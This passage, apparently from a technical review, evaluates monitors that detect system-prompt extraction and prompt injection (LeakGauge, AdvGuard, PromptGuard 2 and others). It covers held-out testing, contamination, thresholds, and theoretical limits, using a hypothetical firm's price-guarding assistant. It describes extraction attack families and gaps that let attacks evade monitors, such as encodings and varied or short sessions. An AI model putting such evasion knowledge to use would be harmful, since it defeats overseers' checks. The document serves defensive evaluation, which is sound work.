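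Neither control shows how much the unseen templates differed from the training templates. The test on unseen templates contains 3,700 attacks, but the sample counts imply only about 25 templates, each used against 148 prompts. They come from the same two collections as the training templates, and choosing templates at random can easily put one version of a request in the training set and another in the test set. The legitimate messages were factual questions from a public dataset, which are easy to tell apart from requests for hidden text. The results are good evidence that LeakGauge does not depend on exact wording, but weaker evidence about how it handles a new method of attack.

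Zhang and colleagues also trained LeakGauge on Raccoon alone and tested it on LeakDojo, where it reached an AUROC of 0.996 on the one model they tried. LeakDojo was an unseen source, although both collections consist of requests for hidden text.

### AdvGuard on an unseen family

Nayan and colleagues went further with AdvGuard by keeping whole families of attacks out of the training data. AdvGuard first uses a text classifier to block openly suspicious messages, then looks for clusters of similar messages within a session.

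AdvGuard converts each new message into an embedding and links it to the most similar earlier message in the session if their similarity exceeds a threshold, which the builders set using 10,000 legitimate messages. Someone who keeps rephrasing the same request therefore creates a growing cluster, while unrelated questions mostly stay separate. AdvGuard adds up the similarities in each cluster and uses a standard statistical test to identify unusually large totals.

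A large cluster can also come from someone editing a document line by line, so a second classifier examines the clusters that stand out. It is a graph neural network, a type of model that learns from how things are connected. It receives the pattern and strength of the links, but none of the words. If it identifies an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session. AdvGuard starts analyzing a cluster only when it contains 30 messages, and relies on the text classifier until then.

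The researchers excluded one of four attack families from training and validation, tested the monitor on it, and did this for each family in turn. Mean recall in this leave-one-family-out test was 99.98%, with no false positives. Each round used about 2,000 test graphs, half of them from attacks. The rates are therefore calculated per cluster rather than per message, and they don't measure what an attacker could extract before a cluster forms.

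If the attack families are similar to each other, the result is weaker evidence that the monitor blocks attacks it was not trained on. The table also includes block rates for PromptGuard 2, a text classifier that judges one message at a time. Those rates come from a separate test on the same families with five sets of legitimate traffic.

| Family | How it produces messages | Purpose | PromptGuard 2 block rate | AdvGuard recall, family unseen |
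|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yiming Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito | Repeated paraphrasing | Extracting system prompts | 94.5–96.9% | 100% |
| PLeak | Automated optimisation against stand-in models | Extracting system prompts | 56.7–57.4% | 99.9% |
| LeakAgent | An attacking model trained by trial and error | Privacy leaks, including system prompts | 34.9–35.5% | 100% |
| PromptFuzz | Automated mutation of earlier messages | Testing prompt injection | 91.0–94.7% | 100% |

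PromptGuard's scores show that the families differ a good deal in their text, but AdvGuard's graph classifier never receives the text. All four families generate many variations on a request, which produces a cluster of similar messages, so an unseen family may look much like the other three to this classifier. The ablation results also suggest this, because when Nayan and colleagues mixed attacks into ordinary conversations, the statistical test on cluster totals gave 100% recall even without the graph classifier.

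An attack family that extracted data through a few dissimilar questions would be a much harder test. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that an attack can succeed in one message and that the messages in a longer attack may not resemble each other. They list very short sessions and stylistically varied messages among AdvGuard's weak points.

The researchers say PromptFuzz was not specifically designed to reconstruct system prompts. AdvGuard caught it as reliably as the attacks that were, so the graph classifier may be detecting automated probing in general. That would help a company that wants to stop such probing. But because PromptFuzz was not designed for extraction, the test contains three families of extraction attack, not four. The test also did not measure whether AdvGuard catches a patient human who asks varied questions.

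The absence of false positives also warrants caution, because AdvGuard's false-positive rate was between 1.34% and 3.42% in tests with real multi-turn conversations, where legitimate messages also build on each other.

### Released monitors and contamination

A company that buys or downloads an already trained monitor can't hold attacks out of its training data, so it can only test the monitor on attacks that were probably not included. Young (2025) tested ten released guard models this way in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. These models look for harmful requests, such as requests for malware, not data extraction, so the results are about how such monitors handle unfamiliar attacks in general.

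Young compared models' accuracy, the share of correct decisions, on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy dropped to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

The accuracy scores on the public and new prompts are hard to compare directly, because accuracy covers legitimate requests as well as attacks. About 500 of the public prompts were legitimate, but only 10 of the new ones were. Working back from Young's totals, Qwen3Guard blocked about 90% of the public attacks and about a third of the new ones, so it did get worse at blocking attacks. LlamaGuard-3-8B blocked only about a fifth of the attacks in either set, and almost all of its drop in accuracy, from 51.1% to 24.8%, comes from the smaller share of legitimate prompts.

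Granite Guardian's small gap between the two attack sets is also only a weak reason to recommend it, because it blocked only about half of the attacks in each. It wrongly blocked or misjudged about a third of the legitimate requests, and in 11.1% of cases it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

Qwen3Guard may have done so much worse on the new prompts because it had trained on the public ones. The new prompts also differed in style, since many presented a harmful request as corporate or research work, while some of the public datasets are openly harmful. Across all the models, the error rate was 96.8% on the prompts with a corporate framing. Some of these would pass for ordinary business questions, and a monitor that blocked them might also block real employees. Young accepts that the results can't separate the effect of memorisation from that of a change in style. To do that,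 an evaluator would need new prompts in the same style as the public ones.

Training data is contaminated if it contains the test material or close copies of it. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) measured the effect on a related task, finding vulnerabilities in program code, and reports that adding 20% of the test set to the training data raised F1, a score that combines recall with precision, by 0.08 to 0.11. Duplicates in a dataset can cause contamination by accident. When Soltaniani (2026), in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, removed duplicates from a dataset of passwords and keys left in code, the scores of all the detectors changed, and even one of the more robust models lost 7%.

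Outsiders usually can't tell whether a released monitor was trained on the test attacks. Its makers may not publish their training examples. Even if they do, most monitors start from a general language model already trained on much of the internet, which may include the public attack datasets. A low score on new attacks is consistent with contamination but doesn't prove it, and a high score on public attacks doesn't rule it out.

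The problem can also arise when a company trains the monitor itself. LeakGauge's small network had never processed the unseen templates, but the guarded model whose probabilities it reads may well have, since Raccoon dates from 2024. The guarded model's developer could also have trained it to refuse such requests. Zhang and colleagues found that LeakGauge worked almost as well on models before instruction training (mean AUROC 0.981) as after it (0.991). Refusal training is therefore unlikely to create the signal, but the attack texts could still have been in the original training data.

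One remedy is to keep the test attacks secret. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) withholds the operational details of its attacks to prevent developers from preparing for them. It also prohibits testing any model that helped create the attacks. The drawback of secrecy is that outsiders have to trust the benchmark's organisers that the attacks are varied and effective.

### Running a held-out test

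A company that trains its own monitor can avoid most of these problems if it does things in the right order:

1. **Label the attacks.** Record the template, family and source of every attack, and the source of every legitimate request. Without these labels, nobody can hold out a whole group.

2. **Remove near-duplicates before splitting.** Narendra accepts a source only if at most 5% of its prompts share a run of 13 words with other sources of the same kind, and at most 5% are close paraphrases by embedding similarity (0.85 or higher). Both checks are necessary, since a request of fewer than 13 words can never fail the first. For template-based attacks, it also makes sense to replace the protected data and any surrounding document with a placeholder, so that the comparison is between the attacks themselves.

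3. **Assign whole groups to each set.** All attacks from one template, family or source should go into the same set, depending on which test the company wants to run. The test set needs legitimate requests from a new source too.

4. **Make every choice without the test set.** This includes small choices. Narendra's monitor reads one layer of a guard model, and its builder chose the layer by testing within the training sources. But to settle on a single layer, Narendra pooled these results over all rounds of the test. Each source was part of the training data in some rounds, so a little information about every test source reached the choice.

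5. **Check that the held-out attacks work.** Run them on the guarded model with no monitor and count the leaks. Someone other than the monitor's builders should do this, so that the builders don't learn from the attacks.

6. **Fix the threshold.** Tehabsim and colleagues set it using legitimate requests that are in neither the training set nor the test set. If C is this set of requests, s(x) is the risk score of request x, and α is the false-positive rate the company will accept, the threshold is

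   τ = the (1 − α) quantile of {s(x) : x in C}

With 1,000 requests and α = 1%, Marlow would set the threshold so that only ten of them score above it. The same threshold should apply to every family, as in *Gate AI* (2026), because the family of an incoming attack is unknown in live use. Some published scores don't use a single fixed threshold. For LeakGauge, Zhang and colleagues report the best F1 that any threshold gives on each test set, which a company could match only if it knew the test attacks in advance.

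7. **Run the test once and report each family separately.** An average can hide a family that the monitor misses completely, as it did with the three held-out encodings. If the builders then improve the monitor in response to the results, those attacks have become part of its development, and the next test needs new ones.

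## What blocking unseen attacks would require

Suppose Marlow follows these steps and its monitor blocks 95% of the held-out attacks. The company would like to conclude that the monitor will also block about 95% of the attacks that people invent next year. For that to follow, three things have to be true:

1. The monitor responds to something that old and new attacks have in common, not to accidents of the training data.
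2. The new attacks are similar enough to the old ones that they still have this feature.
3. The monitor can make sense of anything the guarded model can make sense of. Otherwise an attack can take a form that only the guarded model understands.

Even then, Marlow can only expect a high block rate. A claim that no attack will ever succeed needs a different kind of argument, one about what information can leave the system at all.

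### Learning the attack or learning the dataset

A monitor learns whatever separates the attacks from the legitimate requests in its training data. If the two come from different sources, it may be able to classify them just by recognizing the source. *When Benchmarks Lie* measures this effect for a monitor built as a probe on a language model's activations. It uses 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them attacks. The attacks include jailbreaks, harmful requests, instructions planted in emails or tool results, and attempts to extract a password.

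The study's main test is leave-one-dataset-out testing. The researcher trains the monitor on every dataset except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. If D_i is the dataset left out, f_−i is the monitor trained on all the others, and M is the measure of performance, then:

score_i = M(f_−i, D_i)

The usual alternative is cross-validation, which splits the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part in turn, so prompts from every dataset appear in both training and testing. On Llama-3.1-8B, the monitor's AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on unseen datasets. Across four models, the cross-validation AUROC was always above 0.99, and the reported gap between cross-validation and unseen datasets ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

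Part of this gap could arise because the AUROC on unseen datasets pools scores from separately trained monitors, whose scores may not be on quite the same scale. But accuracy also fell on each of the six datasets that have official test sets, by 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points, when the monitor's training left out that dataset. The losses are also hard to predict. On InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions planted in tool results, the monitor caught 98.9% of the attacks with Llama-3.1-8B but none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

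The activations contain enough information to identify which dataset a prompt came from. A simple classifier picked the right dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% by chance. Its input was the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept.

To find out whether the monitor relies on such information, the study checks how much each feature's weight depends on a single dataset. Let w_j be the weight of feature j when the monitor trains on everything, and w_j^(−i) its weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's retention is the lowest ratio over all datasets:

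r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

A feature with a retention near 1 is useful whichever dataset is left out. One whose weight drops from 2.0 to 0.06 without a certain dataset has a retention of 0.03, so nearly all its apparent value came from that dataset. A feature counts as a shortcut in the study if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Gemma-3-27B. These counts depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, the share of shortcuts rises from 14% to 56% as the cut-off goes from 0.3 to 0.7.

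The study doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Removing all 14 changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight and penalising the monitor for representations that reveal the dataset, also failed to close the gap. They changed the overall result by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst remedy deleted the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Deleting 16 random directions did almost no harm, so some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to identify attacks.

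### The password datasets

Two of the 18 datasets, Mosscap and Gandalf, consist of attempts to extract a password, and the study treats them as one. On Mosscap's test set, the monitor caught 99.5% of attacks. When it had trained on neither dataset, it caught 79.4%. Leaving both out of training makes the test demanding, because no other dataset in the collection specialises in extraction.

The monitor caught 79.4% of the password attacks at a threshold that also flagged about 7% of ordinary prompts. With stricter thresholds, it caught 63.4% of them at a false-positive rate of 4.4%, 54.1% at 3.0%, and 11.5% at 0.4%.

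Both figures may be poor guides to a real deployment, because every prompt in these two datasets is an attack and comes with the same system prompt about guarding a password. A monitor trained on them could learn to treat that system prompt as a sign of an attack. It would then score very well on Mosscap's test set but block everyone who wrote to that assistant in a real deployment. The study doesn't show that the monitor learned this, but Mosscap accounted for six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama, more than any other dataset.

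PromptGuard 2 caught all the password attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, which appears much better, but it received the system prompt with each attack. To tell whether it was reacting to the attack or to the system prompt, an evaluator would need legitimate messages sent to the same assistant. Marlow can avoid this problem by collecting its attacks and legitimate requests under the same system prompt.

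### Different test sets, different winners

A smaller study, *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026), suggests that ordinary test results don't even show which monitor will perform best on new data. Akinrele and Gowda trained a range of detectors on three datasets of harmful requests and prompt injections, set each detector's threshold on validation data, and then tested it on three unseen collections. One paired harmful requests with ordinary instructions, another paired injection attacks with hard negatives (legitimate requests that resemble attacks), and the third was a standard benchmark of injection attacks.

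The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for legitimate requests, over three random divisions of the training data.

| Detector | Familiar sources | Harmful requests | Injections and hard negatives | Standard injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
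| Sentence embeddings with hand-written rules | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

Of these four detectors, the one that only counts words and word pairs was the weakest on familiar sources and the strongest on the hard negatives. A company choosing by performance on familiar sources would have picked RoBERTa, a small language model whose score fell by about 0.3 on both injection collections. LLM Guard, a ready-made detector that the researchers did not retrain, was also uneven, scoring 0.72 on the standard injections and 0.45 on the collection with hard negatives.

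The detectors' exact ranking means little because some of the differences between them are smaller than the variation between training runs, and RoBERTa and DeBERTa are practically tied on harmful requests. The detectors also had only 694 training prompts, so a better-trained monitor's score might drop less. But RoBERTa's drop is far too large to be noise, and its score of 0.95 did not predict it.

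### Does LeakGauge detect something that leaks share?

It is more plausible that LeakGauge detects a feature common to extraction attacks, because its score depends on the probability the guarded model assigns to a sentence announcing a disclosure. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea in three ways, all with system prompts as the protected data.

In one test, LeakGauge was trained on English, and the protected prompts were then translated into five other languages. The table gives the AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B for the disclosure sentence and for the version that uses the opening words of the protected text, with both prompts and attack templates unseen.

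| Language of the protected text | Disclosure sentence | Start of protected text |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.975 | 0.923 |
| Spanish | 0.952 | 0.825 |
| Japanese | 0.983 | 0.647 |
| Chinese | 0.974 | 0.662 |
| Arabic | 0.985 | 0.719 |
| Korean | 0.954 | 0.714 |

The drop in the right-hand column is almost inevitable, because that version kept using the prompt's English opening words after the translation had removed them. The disclosure sentence never contained any protected text, so the translation could harm it less. The attacks were all in English, so the test supports using LeakGauge to protect a Japanese system prompt but provides no evidence about attacks written in Japanese.

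Changing the goal of the attack is a harder test. Zhang and colleagues trained LeakGauge on attacks that ask for the protected text word for word, then tested it on attacks that ask for the content in another form, such as a translation. The test prompts and templates were also unseen. Detection using the disclosure sentence had a mean AUROC of 0.939 over eleven models, compared with 0.829 using the start of the protected text.

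Eight of the eleven models behind this mean scored at least 0.988, and the other three scored between 0.779 and 0.801. When the researchers trained on the new type of attack instead, those three models scored at least 0.993. The word probabilities therefore distinguished these attacks from ordinary requests on all eleven models, but on three of them a network trained on word-for-word attacks had not learned the right pattern. A common signal helps only if the monitor learns to use it from the training attacks. The main LeakGauge tests would not have revealed this failure, since the same three models scored 0.953 to 0.968 there.

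The last of these experiments changed the model's internal state and left the text alone. On Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues sorted attacks by whether the reply contained at least half of the protected text, measured by LCS recall. They averaged the activations at the end of the input for each group and took the difference:

v = mean activation when the attack leaked − mean activation when it did not

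Both groups consist of attacks, so v represents the difference between successful and failed attacks, not between attacks and ordinary requests. The researchers then replaced the model's activations h with h + αv for 1,024 attacks and 1,024 legitimate requests. Positive values of α generally raised both LeakGauge's risk score and the share of protected text in the replies, and negative values generally lowered both.

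The wording of the messages was the same throughout, so it can't explain these changes. This is good evidence that LeakGauge's score is connected to something inside the model that affects leaking, but it doesn't show that every leak involves the same internal change. The experiment covers only one model. It also measured leaks by LCS recall, so a reply that translated the whole prompt would have counted as a failed attack.

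Models also do not all share a single pattern. A network trained on one model often worked on a related one, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.97 for the same-family pairs that Zhang and colleagues highlight. But a network trained on Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.538 on Llama-3.1-8B, little better than guessing. A company that replaces its guarded model should therefore retrain and retest this kind of monitor.

Some leaks may not produce the signal at all. Fairoze and colleagues used requests for random numbers, which probably don't make a sentence announcing a disclosure more likely, because the model isn't about to disclose anything in the ordinary sense.

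### How far new attacks can be from old ones

Learning theory has a standard result on how much worse a classifier can do when its data changes. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved it in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). Let S be the source distribution, meaning the kind of traffic the monitor trained on, and T the target distribution, the traffic it will face. Let H be the set of all monitors that the builders' method could have produced, and h the one they chose. If ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are its error rates on the two kinds of traffic, then:

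ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The builders can estimate ε_S(h) with an ordinary test. The middle term measures how different the two kinds of traffic are from the monitors' point of view. It is the largest possible change, between S and T, in how often two monitors from H disagree:

½ d(S, T) = max over h, h′ in H of | P_S[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − P_T[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] |

This ranges from 0 to 1. (Strictly, it is a supremum, since there may be no single largest value.) The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any one monitor in H could achieve on the two kinds of traffic:

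λ = min over h in H of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)]

If λ is large, no monitor of this type can handle both the old traffic and the new.

To prove the bound, let h* be the monitor that achieves λ. On new traffic, h can only be wrong where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on new traffic is at most their rate on old traffic plus ½ d(S, T). On old traffic, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

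Suppose Marlow's monitor has an error rate of 1% on familiar traffic, the middle term is 0.05 and λ is 0.02. Its error rate on the new traffic is then at most 8%. That bound would be reassuring if the traffic had changed by accident, for example because the sales staff started asking about a new range of pumps.

But an attacker chooses part of T, and can do so after the company has settled on a monitor. They can look for messages on which that monitor and a better one would disagree, which increases the middle term. They can also look for messages that no monitor in H would recognise, which increases λ. Once the terms add up to 1 or more, the bound is uninformative, because an error rate can't exceed 100% anyway. Marlow also can't check how close the sum is to 1. Estimating d(S, T) requires a sample of the new traffic, and estimating λ requires a sample with correct labels. Neither sample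 exists for attacks that nobody has written yet.

Even a low bound on the error rate can be misleading, because it counts missed attacks and blocked legitimate requests together. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, a monitor that misses every attack and never blocks a legitimate request has an error rate of 0.1%. Marlow could give attacks and legitimate requests equal weight, but a monitor with an error rate of 8% could still miss 16% of attacks if it blocked no legitimate requests.

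A monitor can work on new traffic even when the bound gives only a weak guarantee. If H is a set of ordinary linear classifiers, and one of them can tell old traffic from new with balanced accuracy a, the middle term is at least 2a − 1. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a linear classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. Telling one dataset from the rest with similar accuracy would make the middle term about 0.93, so the bound would guarantee almost nothing. Yet the AUROC on unseen datasets was 0.912 on Llama-3.1-8B.

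That AUROC is a reasonable forecast of the monitor's performance on the next public dataset if its creators work much like those of the earlier datasets. But an attacker has no reason to write typical examples, and according to the study, its test doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

### Attacks that only the guarded model understands

In Rahman and Kim's test with encodings, the guarded model had an ability that the monitor lacked. GPT-4o could write in ROT13, which the monitor could not decode.

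Most monitors are deliberately smaller and cheaper than the model they guard, so gaps of this kind are likely. Some gaps come from the input format. *When Benchmarks Lie* could not test PromptGuard 2 or LlamaGuard on attacks that arrive through an agent's tools, because neither can accept the tool descriptions that the guarded model receives.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved limits on what filters can detect when they work outside the guarded model, without using its weights or internal signals. The proofs rest on standard assumptions from cryptography. The main theorem is about filters on inputs. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model, and a way of writing harmful prompts for it, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent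 ones. This holds even if the filter's builders could query the model as much as they liked during training.

Another theorem covers filters on outputs. For any language model, there is a second model of similar speed and a definition of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter uses more computing time than the model.

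These proofs show that bad cases exist. Ball and colleagues built the models specifically for the proofs and accept that one of them may behave in a contrived way. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks, which is a fair reason for caution. The theorems rule out a general guarantee that a fast enough outside filter can be made to work for every model, but they don't estimate how often a monitor on a commercial assistant would fail.

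The theorems also concern harmful content rather than disclosure, a difference that matters most for output filters. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. A reply that discloses Marlow's price is almost as easy to recognise, unless it encodes the price or only gives enough information to work it out.

One option is to make the monitor as capable as the guarded model. Ball and colleagues object that the company would then have to ask how far it can trust the monitor, and why it doesn't use the monitor in place of the original model. This objection is weaker for data protection. Marlow worries that its assistant is easy to manipulate, not that it is plotting against the company, and a second copy of the same model could check messages without being given the price. But the checks would cost about as much as running the assistant,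 and a message that manipulates one copy might manipulate both.

The theorems do not cover monitors that read the guarded model's internal signals, because these monitors use the model's own processing of the message. This is probably the best theoretical argument for LeakGauge and for probes on activations. However, LeakGauge takes its reading before the model writes anything, so it misses much of the processing in a model that reasons at length.

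### Limiting what can leave

Testing a sample of attacks cannot prove that all attacks fail. If Marlow's monitor blocked all 1,000 randomly chosen attacks in a test, it could still miss up to 0.3% of attacks, at 95% confidence, assuming future attacks come from the same distribution. A claim about every possible attack has to be about the information that leaves the system, whatever the attacker writes.

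Computer security has had a precise form of this idea since Goguen and Meseguer introduced non-interference in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). Let O(x, s) be everything a user can observe after sending the messages x, when the secret is s. A system satisfies non-interference if

O(x, s) = O(x, s′) for all messages x and all possible secrets s and s′

This condition means that changing the secret changes nothing the user can observe. Language models choose their words partly at random, so each possible reply must be as probable under one secret as under the other. If the condition holds, the replies contain no information about the secret. An attacker can't get round it with new wording, because x covers every message anyone could send.

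Marlow's assistant fails this test because doing its job reveals the agreed price. Suppose the price agreed with the largest customer is either 412 or 450 pounds, and a salesperson asks whether they may quote another customer 430. The assistant should agree if the price is 412 and refuse if it is 450, since 430 would then undercut the largest customer. The salesperson can therefore work out the price from the answer. If the price could be any whole number of pounds from 1 to 1,000, ten well-chosen questions of this kind would reveal it, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 cases. An honest human clerk answering the same questions would leak just as much. The lowest-scoring attack in Marlow's first trial also worked this way, and the monitor treated it as an ordinary price query.

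The company can reduce the leak only by giving up some of the assistant's usefulness.

| Design | What staff can learn about the price | What Marlow gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant answers every price check | All of it, after about ten questions | Nothing |
| Staff get three price checks in total | At most which of eight groups it belongs to | Most price checks |
| A manager receives the result and staff see the same message either way | Nothing from the assistant | Immediate answers |
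| The assistant never receives the price | Nothing from the assistant | The price check |

The last two designs satisfy non-interference towards the staff. The limit of three checks doesn't, but it caps how much they can learn about the price. Three yes-or-no answers can sort 1,000 prices into at most eight groups, so at least one group contains 125 prices or more. The cap has to apply to all staff together, since they can compare answers. It also has to cover anything else that varies with the price, such as how long a reply takes.

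The definition also covers leaks that are easy to overlook. A monitor that blocks any reply containing "412" violates non-interference, because whether a reply gets through now depends on the price. A model that never writes its secret, as in the experiments by Fairoze and colleagues, also violates it if avoiding the secret makes its replies different from those it would give with another secret.

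A guarantee can also hold against every attack but cover only one kind of leak. The output guard in the survey by Liu and colleagues rules out long copied passages, even under attacks nobody has thought of yet, but a reply can still give the same facts in other words.

The simplest way to get a strong guarantee for a document store is to check permissions before the search. If the search program only looks at documents the user may read, the replies can't depend on any other documents. OWASP's advice to keep passwords out of the prompt works for the same reason. Neither measure helps with a report that users may ask about but not read, because the replies have to depend on it.

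Gupta (2025), in *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, tried to enforce a limit inside the language model. The method gives each token a signed label recording where it came from and how far to trust it, with the system prompt trusted most and web pages least. It then uses these labels to restrict attention, the step in which a model combines information from different tokens. Gupta reports that none of 346 attacks succeeded, compared with about half with no defence. On ten kinds of ordinary task, 93.1% of the output tokens matched those of the unmodified model, and the average response time rose from 4.4 to 9.2 seconds.

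The paper presents this as a mathematical guarantee, but the argument has a serious gap. The rule as printed prevents less trusted tokens from drawing on more trusted ones, which would keep a system prompt away from the user. The theorem is the reverse, that less trusted tokens can't influence more trusted ones, and the printed rule doesn't ensure this. The experiment also modified only 20 of the model's 32 layers, so information could still pass through the others. Without a sound proof, the evidence is limited to a fairly small sample of attacks.

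The printed rule would also limit an assistant more than the 93.1% suggests. A reply takes on the lowest trust level in the conversation so far, so it could not draw on the system prompt at all, and the assistant could not follow its instructions. Gupta acknowledges that applications that must combine system text with user text would require a different design. Marlow's assistant is one, because it must compare the confidential price with the quote that a salesperson types in.

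## False alarms and the choice of threshold

A monitor that blocks every message would pass any test that consists only of attacks, and one that blocks 90% of messages at random would block about 90% of the attacks without distinguishing them from harmless messages. A block rate therefore can't be interpreted without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

Scores that combine both kinds of error can also flatter such a monitor. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of blocked messages that are attacks:

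F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a monitor blocks everything, its recall is 1 and its precision is the share of attacks in the test set. When Zhang and colleagues tested LeakGauge on retrieved documents, they used about two attacks for every ordinary query. Blocking everything would have given an F1 of 0.80 on that test.

### From Raccoon to LeakDojo

Zhang and colleagues also compared LeakGauge with other monitors at detecting system-prompt extraction. They trained or configured the monitors on attacks from Raccoon and tested them on attacks from LeakDojo, with Llama-3.1-8B as the guarded model. They tested two text classifiers, PromptGuard 2 and PIGuard, both as released and after fine-tuning on Raccoon. Attention-Tracker and I'vDtL use the guarded model's internal signals.

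| Monitor | AUROC | Best F1 | Attacks caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2, released | 0.838 | 0.866 | 33.3% |
| PromptGuard 2, fine-tuned | 0.927 | 0.870 | 85.4% |
| PIGuard, released | 0.921 | 0.870 | 66.7% |
| PIGuard, fine-tuned | 0.961 | 0.858 | 87.2% |
| Attention-Tracker | 0.985 | 0.972 | 93.1% |
| I'vDtL | 0.995 | 0.987 | 94.7% |
| LeakGauge | 0.996 | 0.983 | 96.3% |

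Fine-tuning PromptGuard 2 raised the share of attacks it caught at a 5% false positive rate from 33.3% to 85.4%, but its F1 score did not reflect this improvement. Fine-tuning PIGuard raised the share it caught by 20 percentage points, although its F1 fell slightly.

These gains are not visible in the F1 scores because the table lists each monitor's best F1 across all thresholds. When the released PromptGuard 2 blocks at most 5% of legitimate requests, it catches at most 33.3% of attacks, so its F1 could not exceed 0.50 even with perfect precision. Its F1 of 0.866 must therefore come from a threshold that blocks more than 5% of legitimate requests.

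AUROC rose with fine-tuning, but it averages over all false-positive rates, including ones that no company would accept. The released PIGuard and the fine-tuned PromptGuard 2 have almost the same AUROC, but at a 5% false-positive rate, PIGuard misses a third of the attacks and PromptGuard 2 misses about a seventh.

The released classifiers were at a disadvantage because they were built to detect prompt injection in general. The results are a good reason to train a monitor on extraction attacks, but a weaker reason to prefer LeakGauge in particular, because the test covers only one guarded model. The last column also somewhat overstates every monitor's performance, because its thresholds were set using the test's own legitimate requests.

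### Setting the threshold

Builders choose a threshold on validation data, and the result depends on what they try to maximise. Akinrele and Gowda took the threshold with the highest macro-F1. *Gate AI* looks for the best F1 among thresholds that respect a cap on false positives:

θ\* = the θ that maximises F1(θ), subject to FPR(θ) ≤ 1%

The choice of a 1% false-alarm rate is a judgement about how many false alarms users will tolerate. According to *Gate AI*, operators report that users start to ignore or bypass a monitor when the rate goes much above this.

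Without a cap on false alarms, the threshold with the best F1 can be unusable. Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler version of LeakGauge that compares the probability of a sentence that announces a disclosure with the probability of a refusal. They chose the threshold with the highest F1 on part of the training data. On unseen prompts and templates, this threshold blocked 26.9% of ordinary questions when the guarded model was GLM-5.2 and 61.8% when it was Llama-3.1-8B.

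A cap on false alarms only works if the builders have enough legitimate requests to set the threshold accurately. Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 prompts to set a threshold for a 5% cap, so only ten scored above it. They calculated that chance alone could produce a measured rate of up to about 9% on similar prompts. With a 1% cap, the threshold would depend on just two of the 200 prompts.

A company that retrains its monitor has to set the threshold again. In *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same detector five times, changing only the random seed. The threshold with the best validation F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although F1 on the test set hardly varied.

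### New users and new kinds of input

A carefully chosen threshold can fail when the legitimate traffic changes. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied them to prompts from real chatbot users. One of the jailbreak detectors they tested, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and malicious examples. Its threshold was set for a false-positive rate of 5%, but the actual rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the guarded model. Equally small samples of real users' prompts gave better thresholds, so the number of prompts does not explain the failure.

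Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts lowered MTK's false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but MTK then caught fewer attacks. On Llama-2, its average detection rate over twelve attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The original threshold, which gave the higher detection rate, had blocked 23.6% of real users' harmless prompts.

For some attack families, a tiny change in the threshold greatly changes the share of attacks caught. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 against one family but caught only 11.4% of its attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%. At a rate of 7.6% it caught all of them, because the attacks' scores lie very close together. When Tehabsim and colleagues aimed for 1% false positives, none of the four detectors that read internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, despite mean AUROCs as high as 0.962.

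The form of the input also affects the false alarm rate. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors on the text that tools return to agents. Liu obtained text that was certainly harmless by replaying the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without an attacker or a language model. At their default thresholds, the detectors ranged from blocking none of this text to blocking over 90% of it. One detector, PIGuard, gave a risk score of 1.00 to a message confirming a password change.

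A detector with a low false-positive rate on ordinary writing could still have a high rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2, another released detector, blocked 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs. One blocked output can stop a whole task, and Liu estimates that ProtectAI v2 would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks.

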